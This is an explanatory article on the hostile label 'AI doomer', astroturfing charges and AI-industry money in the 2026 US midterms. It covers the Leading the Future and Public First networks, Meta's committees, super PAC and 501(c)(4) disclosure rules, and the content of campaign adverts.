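# Claims about "AI doomers" and AI-industry political spending in the debate over AI policy

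## What is an "AI doomer", and what counts as astroturfing?

"AI doomer" is a mostly hostile name for someone who thinks advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction. Astroturfing is making paid or centrally directed advocacy look like the independent view of ordinary people, experts or journalists. The two subjects became linked in American politics between August 2025 and the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, when AI companies, their executives and their investors put large sums into groups that campaign on AI regulation. People who warn of catastrophe faced accusations that wealthy donors pay for their views, that they serve the commercial interests of AI companies, or that they incite violence. During this period, some of the political groups with industry money concealed who was speaking for them.

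### The label and the people under it

The word "doomer" is older than the debate over AI. By 2008, it was in use on internet forums about "peak oil", the point at which oil production was expected to begin to decline. In 2018, users of the message board 4chan made it the name of a cartoon character, a man in his twenties who had given up. Writers on climate change soon applied it to people who thought disaster was unavoidable. People who studied the dangers of AI had their own shorthand, "p(doom)", for the probability a person assigns to an AI catastrophe. That term spread well beyond specialists in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4.

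People who warn of catastrophic risk from AI argue that companies are trying to build systems more capable than people, that nobody yet has a reliable way to make such systems act as people intend, and that these systems could kill very large numbers of people or permanently end human control. They disagree about the odds. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes two of them. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work (getting AI to behave as intended) at Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris puts the chance of a disaster within a single year that would leave the reader dead, enslaved or caught up in the collateral damage at "maybe 20%".

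Older uses of "doomer" suggest a despair that few of these people feel. AISafety.info's *What is an "AI doomer"?*, a page by specialists and volunteers who explain AI risk to newcomers, distinguishes three views. Many AI researchers, and some heads of AI companies, think extinction is plausible enough to justify sacrifices to prevent it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the research institute MIRI think it is highly probable but still worth fighting. Hardly anyone holds the third, fatalist view that extinction is inevitable and effort is pointless.

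According to the same page, Rob Bensinger has proposed replacing the label with terms based on how probable people think doom is. Bensinger would call people "AGI-wary" if they put the probability at around 2–20%, "AGI-alarmed" at 20–80% and "AGI-grim" above that. "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Hubinger's figure would fall in the "AGI-wary" range or higher. The terms have not caught on, and they describe only a person's estimate of the risk, whereas "doomer" conflates that estimate with views on policy. Two people who both say 10% may want different policies, one a ban and the other a reporting law.

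TechTarget, a technology publisher, found that "AI doomer" is used more often as an insult than as a self-description. In the forum post *some reasons to not say doomer*, a writer who had taken the word to mean someone who puts the probability of doom above 80% asked a few people at a party what it meant and got several different definitions. The post's main objection is that the label makes a belief part of people's identity, so they defend it when new evidence might otherwise change their minds.

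Opponents of AI regulation have made the most political use of the term "doomer". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's lead adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", as Roytburg reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025). According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), political committees with Silicon Valley money apply the word to the whole community of AI safety groups, which work to reduce catastrophic risk through research, advocacy or publicity. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, blamed rhetoric from "doomers" after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of the company's chief executive.

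Critics of the industry use the word too. In *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, the journalist Kat Tenbarge (2026) disputes the extinction claim, pairs "AI doomerism" with "AGI hype", and alleges a campaign by billionaires to profit from panic. Elsewhere in the press the term is close to neutral. Hong (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*, presents the head of the leading AI chipmaker as an opponent of "AI doomerism". Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* uses the word to introduce interviews with eminent scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

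The word "doomer" is therefore applied to people with little in common, including Yudkowsky, who thinks extinction is likely, and the protesters of Stop AI, who want development to halt. It is also applied to supporters of modest reporting rules, such as California's SB 53, which requires disclosures from AI developers and protects whistleblowers, and to employees of AI companies and sometimes the companies themselves. Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025) that Sacks had accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that the company was spreading alarm to obtain rules that suit it. The news site The Decoder connected the attack to Anthropic's support for SB 53. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the criticism "perplexing".

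A philanthropist who funds warnings about AI and a company that hopes to gain from regulation have different motives and leave different records, so proof against one isn't proof against the other. A Stop AI protester, meanwhile, wants Hubinger's employer to stop what it is doing.

### How money reaches an election advert

Accusations about who pays whom run up against disclosure law, which treats different kinds of organisation very differently. A traditional political action committee (PAC) may take no more than $5,000 a year from any individual. Two court decisions in 2010, *Citizens United v. FEC* and *SpeechNow v. FEC*, opened the way for the super PAC, which has no such ceiling, according to Campaign Legal Center's *PACs, Super PACs and More*, a guide from a group that presses for stricter rules. A super PAC may accept unlimited sums from individuals, companies, unions and other committees.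 The list of forbidden donors in the FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs* is short: foreign nationals, federal contractors, national banks and federally chartered corporations. (The FEC, or Federal Election Commission, is the agency that enforces federal campaign finance law.)

A super PAC can raise unlimited money but may not give any of it directly to a candidate or party. It spends the money on independent expenditures instead. The FEC's *Making independent expenditures* defines these as communications that expressly urge the election or defeat of an identifiable candidate and are not made in cooperation with, or at the request of, any candidate or party. An advert counts as express advocacy if it uses a phrase such as "Smith for Congress", or if a reasonable person could read it only as a call to elect or defeat someone. The advert must name whoever paid for it and state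 that no candidate authorised it, and the sponsor must report the spending to the FEC, in some cases within 24 or 48 hours.

The independence requirement is narrower than it sounds. To decide whether an advert was coordinated, the commission looks at who paid for it, what it covers, and what contact the payer had with the campaign. An advert is coordinated if the campaign asks for it or helps decide its content or timing. A super PAC's use of material from the candidate's public website does not by itself count as coordination. According to the Campaign Legal Center, the commission has never fined a super PAC for coordinating with a candidate.

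The other main vehicle is the 501(c)(4), a "social welfare" nonprofit named after a section of the tax code. It may campaign in elections as long as campaigning is not its primary activity. The Congressional Research Service's *501(c)(4)s and Campaign Activity* notes that it is unclear how to measure this, and that the tax authority has been criticized for issuing no guidance. A common interpretation is that campaigning must take up less than half of a year's spending. The nonprofit describes its campaign activity in a public part of its tax return. It also lists its large donors for the tax authority, but their identities are not public. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment* suggests this relative anonymity as one explanation for the growth in campaigning by such groups.

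A 501(c)(4) may also give money to a super PAC. The super PAC must then disclose its donor, but it only has to name the nonprofit. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* (2016) notes that the original source of the money is not necessarily disclosed. Political spending whose original source is not made public is called "dark money".

To illustrate the difference, suppose an investor named Dana Reed has $1 million to spend on defeating a member of Congress who favours AI regulation. Suppose also that there are two friendly organisations, a super PAC called Tomorrow PAC and a 501(c)(4) called Tomorrow Action.

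| Route of the $1 million | Who the advert names as payer | What the public finds in election filings |
|---|---|---|
| Reed gives to Tomorrow PAC | Tomorrow PAC | Dana Reed gave $1 million |
| Reed gives to Tomorrow Action, which gives to Tomorrow PAC | Tomorrow PAC | Tomorrow Action gave $1 million |
| Reed gives to Tomorrow Action, which buys the advert itself | Tomorrow Action | Tomorrow Action spent $1 million; Reed's name is generally absent unless Reed gave the money for election adverts |

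Viewers see the same advert under the first two routes. Only someone who looks up the filings would notice a difference, and under the second route they could trace the money only as far as Tomorrow Action. If the limit is just under half of annual spending, the nonprofit routes also require Tomorrow Action to spend more than $1 million on other things in the same year, which can include advocacy about AI. A nonprofit's advert that praises the technology and mentions no candidate is not an independent expenditure, so it requires neither the notice nor the report.

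Some AI political money comes from named donors, and some passes through nonprofits. Koltai (2026) found in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* that filings name the individuals and the investment firm behind Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes tight AI rules. Two super PACs on the other side reported receiving $15.4 million and $7.9 million from a nonprofit, Public First Action. These filings don't fully show which side conceals its donors, since Anthropic announced its own gifts to Public First Action and Leading the Future's network also includes a 501(c)(4) nonprofit.

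The regulator is also unlikely to settle disputed cases soon. The commission needs four members to act, and CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce* (2026) reported that it was down to two. By December 2026 it had gone 19 months without a quorum, its longest stretch in half a century, according to a New York Times report excerpted in Political Wire's *Federal Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (2026). The absence of a ruling against a group is therefore very little evidence about its conduct.

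### The Fairshake model and the fight over state laws

The AI industry's political groups took their method from the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake, a super PAC funded by crypto companies, spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the approach as amassing a very large fund, using it to punish candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules, and spending freely on allies and potential allies in both parties.

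Two Democrats, Katie Porter and Sherrod Brown, became the standard examples of politicians punished by Fairshake. It spent $10 million against Porter in California's Senate primary, which she lost, and helped unseat Senator Brown of Ohio, a crypto sceptic, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million*. Neither defeat proves that the money decided the race. But a large fund presumably also influences legislators it never advertises against, since they can see what might happen if they oppose the industry. Supporting both parties gives the industry allies whichever side wins.

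Few voters choose a senator for their views on digital tokens, so such a fund can have more influence by advertising on the issues that matter to local voters. Koltai found that AI-funded groups on both sides did the same in 2026, often running adverts that didn't mention AI. Leading the Future also has funding and staff ties to Fairshake. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz was among Fairshake's largest donors before it backed Leading the Future, and Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, is also a Fairshake spokesman.

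The AI groups' main goal is preemption, a federal law or order that overrides or blocks state laws, in this case those on AI. Preemption matters more to them than any single rule because it determines who may write the rules. One federal act could block SB 53 and every comparable statute. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, an idea that OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had supported. The Senate removed the moratorium after objections from both parties. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, an essay hostile to the policy, recounts that President Trump then attempted to impose the ban by executive order in December 2025.

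Supporters of preemption argue that a "patchwork" of state laws would slow American companies and help China. The obvious reply is that blocking state laws without replacing them with federal ones leaves companies with hardly any rules. But preemption can come with a strict federal standard, a weak one or none, so supporting preemption doesn't by itself show how much regulation a group would accept.

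### A test for astroturfing

The term plays on AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass, and on "grassroots" movements, which grow from below. The researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whose work Sacks has cited, makes a charge of this general kind against AI safety groups: theirs is not a grassroots movement but "a top down one", she told readers, because a small circle of donors pays for much of it. Others dispute that picture. To judge such charges by the same standard whoever makes them, five questions are useful:

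1. Did anyone pay the speaker?
2. Did the payer or the speaker hide the payment?
3. Is the speaker a real person or group, under a true identity?
4. Who directed the message?
5. How many people did it reach?

A case counts as astroturfing if somebody hid the payment or direction behind a message, or made up the speaker. Payment alone is weak evidence, because most professional advocates draw a salary from someone. Direction is considered separately because a funder can support a writer without dictating what they write. A sockpuppet, meaning an online account under a false identity, qualifies even if no money changed hands. The size of the audience affects how much astroturfing mattered, but not whether it occurred.

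The evidence will rarely support every answer equally well, so each answer needs its own grade. An answer is admitted if the people responsible have confirmed it. It is documented if a contract, filing, recording, message or similar record supports it. It is inferred if it rests on a pattern, such as shared ownership of websites or identical wording in supposedly unrelated posts. One case can include all three grades. For example, an influencer may admit to a fee and an email may document the instructions, while the identity of the ultimate client is only inferred.

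Open lobbying is not astroturfing, however much it costs, because a company that sends its own lobbyists to oppose a bill does not hide who is speaking. Dark money is more similar, but it hides who funds a sponsor, while astroturfing hides that there is a sponsor at all. When Tomorrow PAC runs an advert with the required notice, viewers know that it comes from a political committee, even if they cannot trace the money to Reed.

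Openly sponsored content isn't astroturfing either, and AI safety groups buy a good deal of it. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that ControlAI, a British nonprofit, paid for an episode of SciShow, author Hank Green's YouTube science channel, that drew 1.8 million views. This is advertising, since the payment is disclosed and the presenters are real. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley, California, is harder to classify. Over eight weeks it supported experienced video creators on condition that 60% of their output dealt with AI's effects on society, a subject broad enough to include jobs as well as catastrophe. The creators are real and the condition is public, but someone who sees a single video knows about the arrangement only if the creator mentions it, so disclosure has to be checked for each video.

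## Which groups spend AI money on elections, and who pays for them?

Two networks account for most of the AI money in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future opposes strict regulation, and four people gave nearly all the money that its super PACs have reported. Public First wants stronger safeguards, and its super PACs get most of their money from a nonprofit that does not disclose most of its donors. Meta has its own committees, and a nonprofit close to the White House plans to spend $100 million.

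### The Leading the Future network

Leading the Future started in August 2025 under two political consultants. Zac Moffatt ran digital campaigns for Republicans, and Josh Vlasto, the Fairshake spokesman, once worked for Democratic politicians in New York. They say they will help candidates of either party who favour a "national regulatory framework" for AI, which they argue is needed for jobs and for competition with China. The news site NOTUS calls the phrase an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their AI laws. Public First's leaders accuse the group of privately fighting all regulation.

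Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page of a campaign finance tracker, lists large gifts totaling $75 million from four people. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave $12.5 million on 22 August 2025 and again on 11 February 2026. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna each gave $12.5 million on 12 September 2025. The tracker lists the founders' combined $50 million under their own names, though press reports often credit it to the firm.

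The other known gifts are small by comparison. The investor Ron Conway gave $500,000 to Think Big, the network's arm for Democratic races. A company belonging to Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data firm Palantir, gave $250,000 to American Mission, the Republican arm. Perplex AI Inc. gave $100,000 to Leading the Future. *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, an article in Transformer, a publication on the politics of AI, describes Perplex AI Inc. as technically separate from the AI search company Perplexity, which may not spend on federal elections because it is a government contractor.

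Leading the Future passes money to its affiliates rather than buying election adverts itself. Transformer's *Leading the Future* (2026) reports that the group sent $5 million each to Think Big and American Mission on 15 December 2025 and again on 24 February 2026. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reports another $10 million each in the second quarter. A state committee, American Mission Florida, got $3 million. In mid-October a fourth federal super PAC, Building the Future, began advertising for candidates who support data centres. Transformer's *Building the Future* (2026) puts its spending at $2.5 million, all for one Senate candidate in South Carolina, and shows no receipts up to 30 September, so voters who saw the first adverts could not look up who had paid for them. Citation Needed, however, attributes the group to the network's usual backers.

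The network's nonprofit, Build American AI, appeared in October 2025. *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*, an Axios article, cited an insider who said the nonprofit would spend at least $10 million by the spring on ads about issues rather than candidates. It went on to fund some of the covert campaigns described in a later section. Leading the Future, the network's super PAC, has given it money, but the amount is unclear. NOTUS reported a gift of $5 million in 2025. That is hard to reconcile with the super PAC's own accounts, which show that it paid out about $11 million that year and that $10 million of this went to its two election arms, leaving about $1 million for everything else. Build American AI has not disclosed any other donors.

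### $100 million, $125 million or $140 million?

The three fundraising totals for Leading the Future come from the group's own announcements, and all exceed what its super PACs have reported receiving. Reports in 2025 differed on the lowest total. Axios wrote in October that the group had announced raising $100 million, while the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, described $100 million as the amount the network expected to raise. In January 2026, the group said that it and its affiliates, including nonprofits, had raised $125 million. By April, it was claiming "more than $140 million", according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*.

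Election filings give lower figures. Leading the Future reported $50.3 million in receipts for 2025. Leading the Future (2026) reported another $25.2 million for the first quarter of 2026, bringing the total to about $75.5 million. Conway's and Lonsdale's gifts to the two arms raise the total to a little over $76 million. Citation Needed's combined figure of $80.8 million is higher, apparently because it counts $5 million twice, once when Leading the Future received it and again when Think Big did.

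Part of the gap must be money that went to nonprofits, which the announcements include and the filings leave out. Another part was probably pledges. In January the group claimed to have raised $125 million and to have $70 million left. If it had received the full $125 million, its affiliates would have had to spend $55 million in under five months. The super PACs had spent little of that, since Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reported that they had raised $50.8 million and still held $49.6 million. Build American AI would have had to spend most of the $55 million within about two months of its launch, although it planned to spread an eight-figure campaign over the winter. The claimed total also rose by only about $15 million between January and April, even though Andreessen and Horowitz alone gave $25 million in that time, which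 suggests that some of their money had already been counted.

Koltai attributes the $125 million to election filings, but other figures make this doubtful. Koltai reports in the same article that Leading the Future paid out about $52 million, which would have left about $73 million. Yet the entire network reported $34 million in cash late in the campaign, according to *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of Sledge's analysis for The Intercept. Receipts of about $76 million fit that balance much better.

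Citation Needed counts $37.6 million in independent expenditures across 50 races. Half supported Republicans and 28% supported Democrats. The remaining $8.2 million was spent opposing one Democrat, Alex Bores, in New York's 12th district.

### The Public First network

Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded the Public First network in late 2025 to counter Leading the Future. Public First supports transparency rules for AI developers and limits on AI chip exports. It opposes preempting state AI laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards than the states have.

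Public First Action is a nonprofit that funds super PACs, whereas its rival, Leading the Future, is a super PAC that funds a nonprofit. By 30 September 2026, Public First Action had given $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, for Democratic races (Transformer, *Jobs and Democracy PAC*, 2026), and $7.9 million to its Republican counterpart, Defending Our Values (Transformer, *Defending Our Values PAC*, 2026). Another $1 million went to a third super PAC, Public First, which runs no adverts and passes nearly all its money to the other two.

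Excluding transfers from one super PAC to another, the three had received about $30 million, about four-fifths of it from Public First Action. The filings don't show who gave the nonprofit that money. Leading the Future's super PACs, by contrast, have named the people behind nearly all the money they have reported. Transformer's article on donors called it ironic that a group campaigning for transparency from AI companies concealed who was paying for its election work. Public First Action declined to discuss its donors. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000 directly to a super PAC, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard", and it is standard in American elections generally.

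Both networks include a nonprofit with secret donors, but those donors fund different kinds of advertising. Build American AI had given nothing to super PACs when Transformer compared the groups in the spring, so its secret donors were funding issue advertising. Public First Action's secret donors fund adverts that ask people to vote for or against a candidate.

Most of the publicly known donors work at AI companies. Transformer's *Public First* (2026) lists $1 million from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, $999,900 from Peter Lofgren, a member of its technical staff, and $400,000 from Jan Leike, who leads its alignment work. In total, Anthropic employees gave $3.15 million, nearly two-thirds of the super PAC's receipts. The list also includes $250,000 from an engineer at Google DeepMind and $5,000 from a researcher at OpenAI.

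Public First Action's overall total is self-reported. Carson told The New York Times in February 2026 that his group had raised nearly $50 million. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that on 30 June the group claimed more than $80 million, including $20 million raised in the previous ten days. Its organisers attributed the surge to a backlash against the industry's spending. A second gift from Anthropic in July would take the total past $100 million. Filings can confirm only the $24.3 million that reached the super PACs by the end of September.

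The super PACs did not always report on time either. In July, the FEC questioned Jobs and Democracy PAC about late reports of its spending before a primary. In the PAC's *Response to Request for Additional Information* (2026), its treasurer acknowledged the concern, said that staff and vendors had new procedures, and blamed the FEC's filing software for two other discrepancies.

### What Anthropic's gifts may pay for

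When Anthropic (2026) announced its first $20 million for Public First Action on 12 February, it said that "vast resources" had gone to political organisations opposed to AI safeguards and that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines". It mentioned no limit on how the money could be used. News organisations, including Transformer, assumed the gift would pay for election adverts.

In April, Transformer asked Anthropic whether its gift to Public First complied with the law that bars government contractors from making political contributions. A spokesperson replied that the company had restricted the money "from being used to influence federal elections". Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* pointed out that neither Anthropic nor Public First had mentioned this restriction in the two months since the announcement. It argued that the misunderstanding had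 probably helped Public First, because politicians and other donors believed a very rich company was backing its election work.

On 21 July, Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million and stated the terms of both gifts more broadly. It said the money was exclusively for Public First Action's "public education and policy mission", and that the ban on using it to sway elections covered state and local races as well as federal ones. The dates below, drawn partly from Citation Needed's *Public First*, show when the nonprofit paid super PACs relative to these announcements.

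| Date | Payment or announcement |
|---|---|
| 24 December 2025 | Public First Action gives $50,000 to a super PAC |
| 12 February 2026 | Anthropic announces its first $20 million |
| 17–24 February | Public First Action gives $5.5 million to its three super PACs |
| April | Anthropic discloses the restriction on its gift |
| 16 April | Public First Action gives $3 million to a super PAC |
| 4 May | Amodei personally gives $1 million to the Public First super PAC |
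| April–June | Public First Action gives nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy |
| 21 July | Anthropic announces its second $20 million |
| 30 September | Public First Action's payments to super PACs reach $24.3 million |

Public First Action's payments to its super PACs are compatible with the restriction, although outsiders have no accounts with which to check whether it was followed. The timing in February looks suspicious because the group had given its super PACs only $50,000 before Anthropic's announcement and gave them $5.5 million within the following 12 days. But if Carson's figure of nearly $50 million that month referred to the nonprofit, the group had plenty of unrestricted money to draw on. It also had plenty for the later transfers, since by its own account it had raised over $60 million from other donors by the end of June.

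A restricted gift can still help an election campaign. If Anthropic pays for polling and public education, Public First Action can save other donors' money for super PACs. If tax rules also require the nonprofit to keep campaigning below half of its spending, it must spend more than $24.3 million on other work to give that amount to super PACs, and Anthropic's $40 million could cover that work alone.

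The restriction also allows adverts about politicians. Public First Action ran one that said New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked viewers to call and urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards". It did not tell anyone how to vote, so it may well count as education. No source shows whether Anthropic's money paid for it.

The public record shows no such limit on Amodei's own $1 million. Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) shows that the super PAC received $3.4 million in the second quarter, almost all from employees of AI companies, and passed on $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy, which was then spending heavily to support Bores.

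It is fair to say that Anthropic's chief executive and staff helped to pay for election adverts. It is inaccurate to call the super PACs "Anthropic's" if that means the company funds them. Citation Needed also overstates the company's role when it says that Anthropic chiefly funds the network. Anthropic is by far the largest known donor, but $40 million would be less than half of the more than $100 million that Public First Action's claims imply.

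### Meta, Innovation Council Action and smaller groups

Meta, the owner of Facebook, stayed out of both networks and set up its own. The tracking site *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026) follows four Meta committees. The two largest are the American Technology Excellence Project, which has $45 million and works on state elections across the country, and a committee for California alone, which has $20 million. Nobody disputes where the money comes from, because the donor is Meta itself. By 22 June, the site had counted $1.9 million of spending for or against candidates by Meta's committees, compared with $26.3 million by Leading the Future and $18.9 million by Public First.

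Innovation Council Action discloses the least about its funding and has not named its donors. It is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit led by Taylor Budowich, a former deputy chief of staff to President Trump, and it says it will spend $100 million. Axios reported that David Sacks backs the group, though this may not mean he has given it money. Axios also reported that the group plans to score members of Congress on their support for the president's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to help and whom to oppose. The group cannot spend most of the $100 million on election campaigning unless it also sets up a super PAC, which Transformer expected it to do.

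Guardrails Alliance is a much smaller super PAC, with nearly $400,000 at the end of June. Democratic organisers founded it with support from technology workers, and it calls for safety rules and workers' rights.

| Group | Aim | Known sources of money | Sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future (super PAC) | A national AI framework in place of state laws | Andreessen, $25m; Horowitz, $25m; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25m | $75.5m received by March 2026 |
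| Think Big and American Mission (super PACs) | The same, in Democratic and Republican races | Leading the Future, $20m each; Conway; Lonsdale's company | $18.7m and $16.3m spent on races |
| Building the Future (super PAC) | Election of candidates who favour data centres | None reported by 30 September | $2.5m spent on one race |
| Build American AI (501(c)(4)) | A national AI framework, through issue campaigns | Leading the Future; others undisclosed | Unknown |
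| Public First Action (501(c)(4)) | AI safeguards; no preemption without stronger federal rules | Anthropic, $40m; others undisclosed | Claimed over $80m by June 2026 |
| Public First (super PAC) | The same | Anthropic employees, $3.2m; Public First Action, $1m | $4.9m received by September |
| Jobs and Democracy (super PAC) | The same, in Democratic races | Public First Action, $15.4m; Public First, $4.1m | $20.7m received by September |
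| Defending Our Values (super PAC) | The same, in Republican races | Public First Action, $7.9m; Public First, $0.3m | $8.4m received by September |
| Meta's four committees | Election of candidates friendly to the AI industry, mainly in the states | Meta | $45m and $20m for the largest two |
| Innovation Council Action (501(c)(4)) | Support for Trump's AI agenda | Undisclosed | Plans to spend $100m |
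| Guardrails Alliance (super PAC) | AI safety rules and workers' rights | Technology workers | Nearly $0.4m in hand in June |

Industry totals depend on which groups a researcher includes. Tech Oversight Project's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026), from a group that campaigns against large technology companies, counted more than $237 million for 17 committees by June. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) put gifts from AI companies and a few leading individuals at over $180 million in September. Both totals include groups with opposing aims, so neither measures how much money goes toward opposing regulation.

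### Is Leading the Future "OpenAI's super PAC"?

OpenAI said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, dated 1 June 2026, that it had never given to a super PAC or a candidate and had no PAC of its own. It said that the Brockmans supported Leading the Future in a personal capacity, and that the company neither directed the group nor had "visibility into their operations". It added that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI" and that groups campaigning on AI should not use "tactics like astroturfing". A spokesperson had already told WIRED that the company had given no funding "or any other support" to Leading the Future or Build American AI.

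The super PACs' filings support the narrow point about money, since OpenAI is not among their known donors. Campaign Legal Center lists the company among the industry's political donors, but gives a combined total for OpenAI, Anthropic, and several executives and investors. In the filings, Andreessen and Horowitz gave twice as much as the Brockmans. If a super PAC belonged to its largest donors' employer, this one would belong to Andreessen Horowitz. Attributing donations to employers would also make OpenAI a backer of Public First, because of the OpenAI researcher's $5,000 donation.

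However, Brockman is OpenAI's president, and in February he told WIRED that his political donations served the company's mission of developing AI for the benefit of humanity, according to Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the industry. The Brockmans also gave $25 million to President Trump's super PAC, MAGA Inc., in September 2025, the same month as their gifts to Leading the Future, the Brennan Center reports.

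Chris Lehane's part is harder to explain as a private matter, because political strategy is his job at OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal reported that Lehane, Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs took part in early conversations in 2025 about the need to promote industry-friendly policies. WIRED reported that Lehane "helped set up" Leading the Future. He had done similar work as an organiser of Fairshake while at the crypto exchange Coinbase. Lehane told WIRED that he was not involved in Leading the Future's daily operations or decisions and had given it no feedback since its launch. His answer concerns the period after the launch, as does most of OpenAI's statement, which does not mention him.

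In June, Nathan Leamer, the executive director of Build American AI, sent the Transformer reporter Veronica Irwin a text that referred to OpenAI as a funder. OpenAI again denied it. Leamer was in a position to know who funded the nonprofit, so his text deserves more weight than an outsider's guess. But he may have been using "OpenAI" as loose shorthand for Brockman, whose money reached the network through Leading the Future. No public filing can show whether OpenAI itself contributed. A bank record or the nonprofit's donor list would, but neither is public.

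In Washington, the distinction between OpenAI and Leading the Future may not matter much. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist there, wrote that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants. Michael Page, a former OpenAI lawyer, believed that the group would not exist in its current form without Lehane, and that Lehane could shut it down. Page asked for corrections and, according to Obsolete, got none, although silence on social media is weak evidence for his claims. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon, however, insisted that the group and the company's policy staff hold opposite views on some issues.

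Calling the group "OpenAI's super PAC" is therefore misleading about who pays for or controls it. According to the public record, OpenAI's president is one of the group's main donors, and the company's head of global affairs reportedly helped set it up. Obsolete argues that OpenAI's leaders deliberately distance themselves from the group so that their employees will not feel responsible for its tactics, but this is an inference about motive. Amodei's gift to Public First raises the same problem on a smaller scale, since an executive's personal donation lets a company benefit from political work that it can also disown.

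### The complaint about Delaware companies

The filings show who gave money to Leading the Future's super PACs, but less about who received it. In May 2026 Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC that super PACs in the network were hiding the recipients of their spending by paying newly registered companies with no public presence. American Mission paid Summit Ridge Media Group, and Think Big paid Lantern Production Consultants. By late October, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, Sledge had traced more than $30 million to new Delaware corporations of this kind. The two super PACs had spent about $35 million on races in total, so most of their election spending probably went through such companies.

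A super PAC must report whom it pays and for what. If it pays an advertising agency directly, anyone can look up the agency, see which other campaigns it works for and check for signs of coordination with a candidate. If it pays a new company that then hires the agency, the filing lists only the new company. Agencies routinely subcontract work, and a super PAC does not ordinarily have to list every subcontractor. The dispute is over whether these new companies do real work or exist to pass money along. Registration in Delaware is not evidence either way, because a large share of American companies register there.

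The super PACs denied wrongdoing in May and said they complied with campaign finance law. Leading the Future did not respond when The Intercept asked for comment in October. The complaint remains an allegation, and the FEC cannot rule on it until the commission has enough members.

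## What did the adverts tell voters, and what happened in New York's 12th district?

A patient reader can find out who paid for an advert from election filings, but most voters see only the advert. In 2026, the adverts from both AI networks often discussed Donald Trump, immigration raids and health care without mentioning AI. A single network could praise one candidate for resisting Trump and another for following him.

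### What the adverts talked about

The broadest evidence comes from Koltai's article for Bellingcat, an investigative journalism group, published the day before the midterms. Koltai examined more than 300 online video advert campaigns, all of which promoted or opposed candidates. The adverts came from Google's Ad Transparency Center, a public archive of political adverts bought through Google, searchable by sponsor. The article's links to the archive cover political videos shown in the United States between 1 January and 23 October 2026.

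That archive includes YouTube but not broadcast television, posted leaflets or Facebook adverts, so it holds only part of what voters saw. Counting campaigns also gives a video that ran for two days the same weight as one that ran for two months.

Koltai found that the adverts often do not mention AI, as did reporters who looked at smaller samples earlier in the year. In February, NBC News' *Ads funded by AI industry are flooding the 2026 election* reported that no advert from either network had yet mentioned AI. By 1 April, AI-linked super PACs had spent a combined $2.8 million supporting at least seven congressional candidates in Texas. The Texas Tribune (2026) noted that these groups had generic names and ran adverts that left out AI. In June, a syndicated report on ArcaMax said the text was so bland that a machine might have written it.

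Both networks changed what they said about Trump to suit the audience. Leading the Future, for example, funded messages both for and against his "Make America Great Again" (MAGA) movement. In Utah, its Democratic arm, Think Big, ran an advert saying voters could trust Ben McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA". In Texas, its Republican arm, American Mission, promoted Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior".

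Public First's network did the same within one state, Texas. Defending Our Values ran an advert for the Republican Carlos De La Cruz, while Jobs and Democracy ran one for the Democrat Colin Allred. Koltai presents the two as an example of adverts that support or criticise Trump depending on the audience. None of these four adverts mentions AI.

Some adverts drew on events from long before the debate over AI policy. Think Big spent more than $1 million each on Jesse Jackson Jr. and Melissa Bean, former members of Congress from Illinois who were trying to return. According to NBC News, the adverts praised them for voting for the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. American Mission spent $500,000 each on biographical adverts for Gober and Laurie Buckhout, a Republican in North Carolina.

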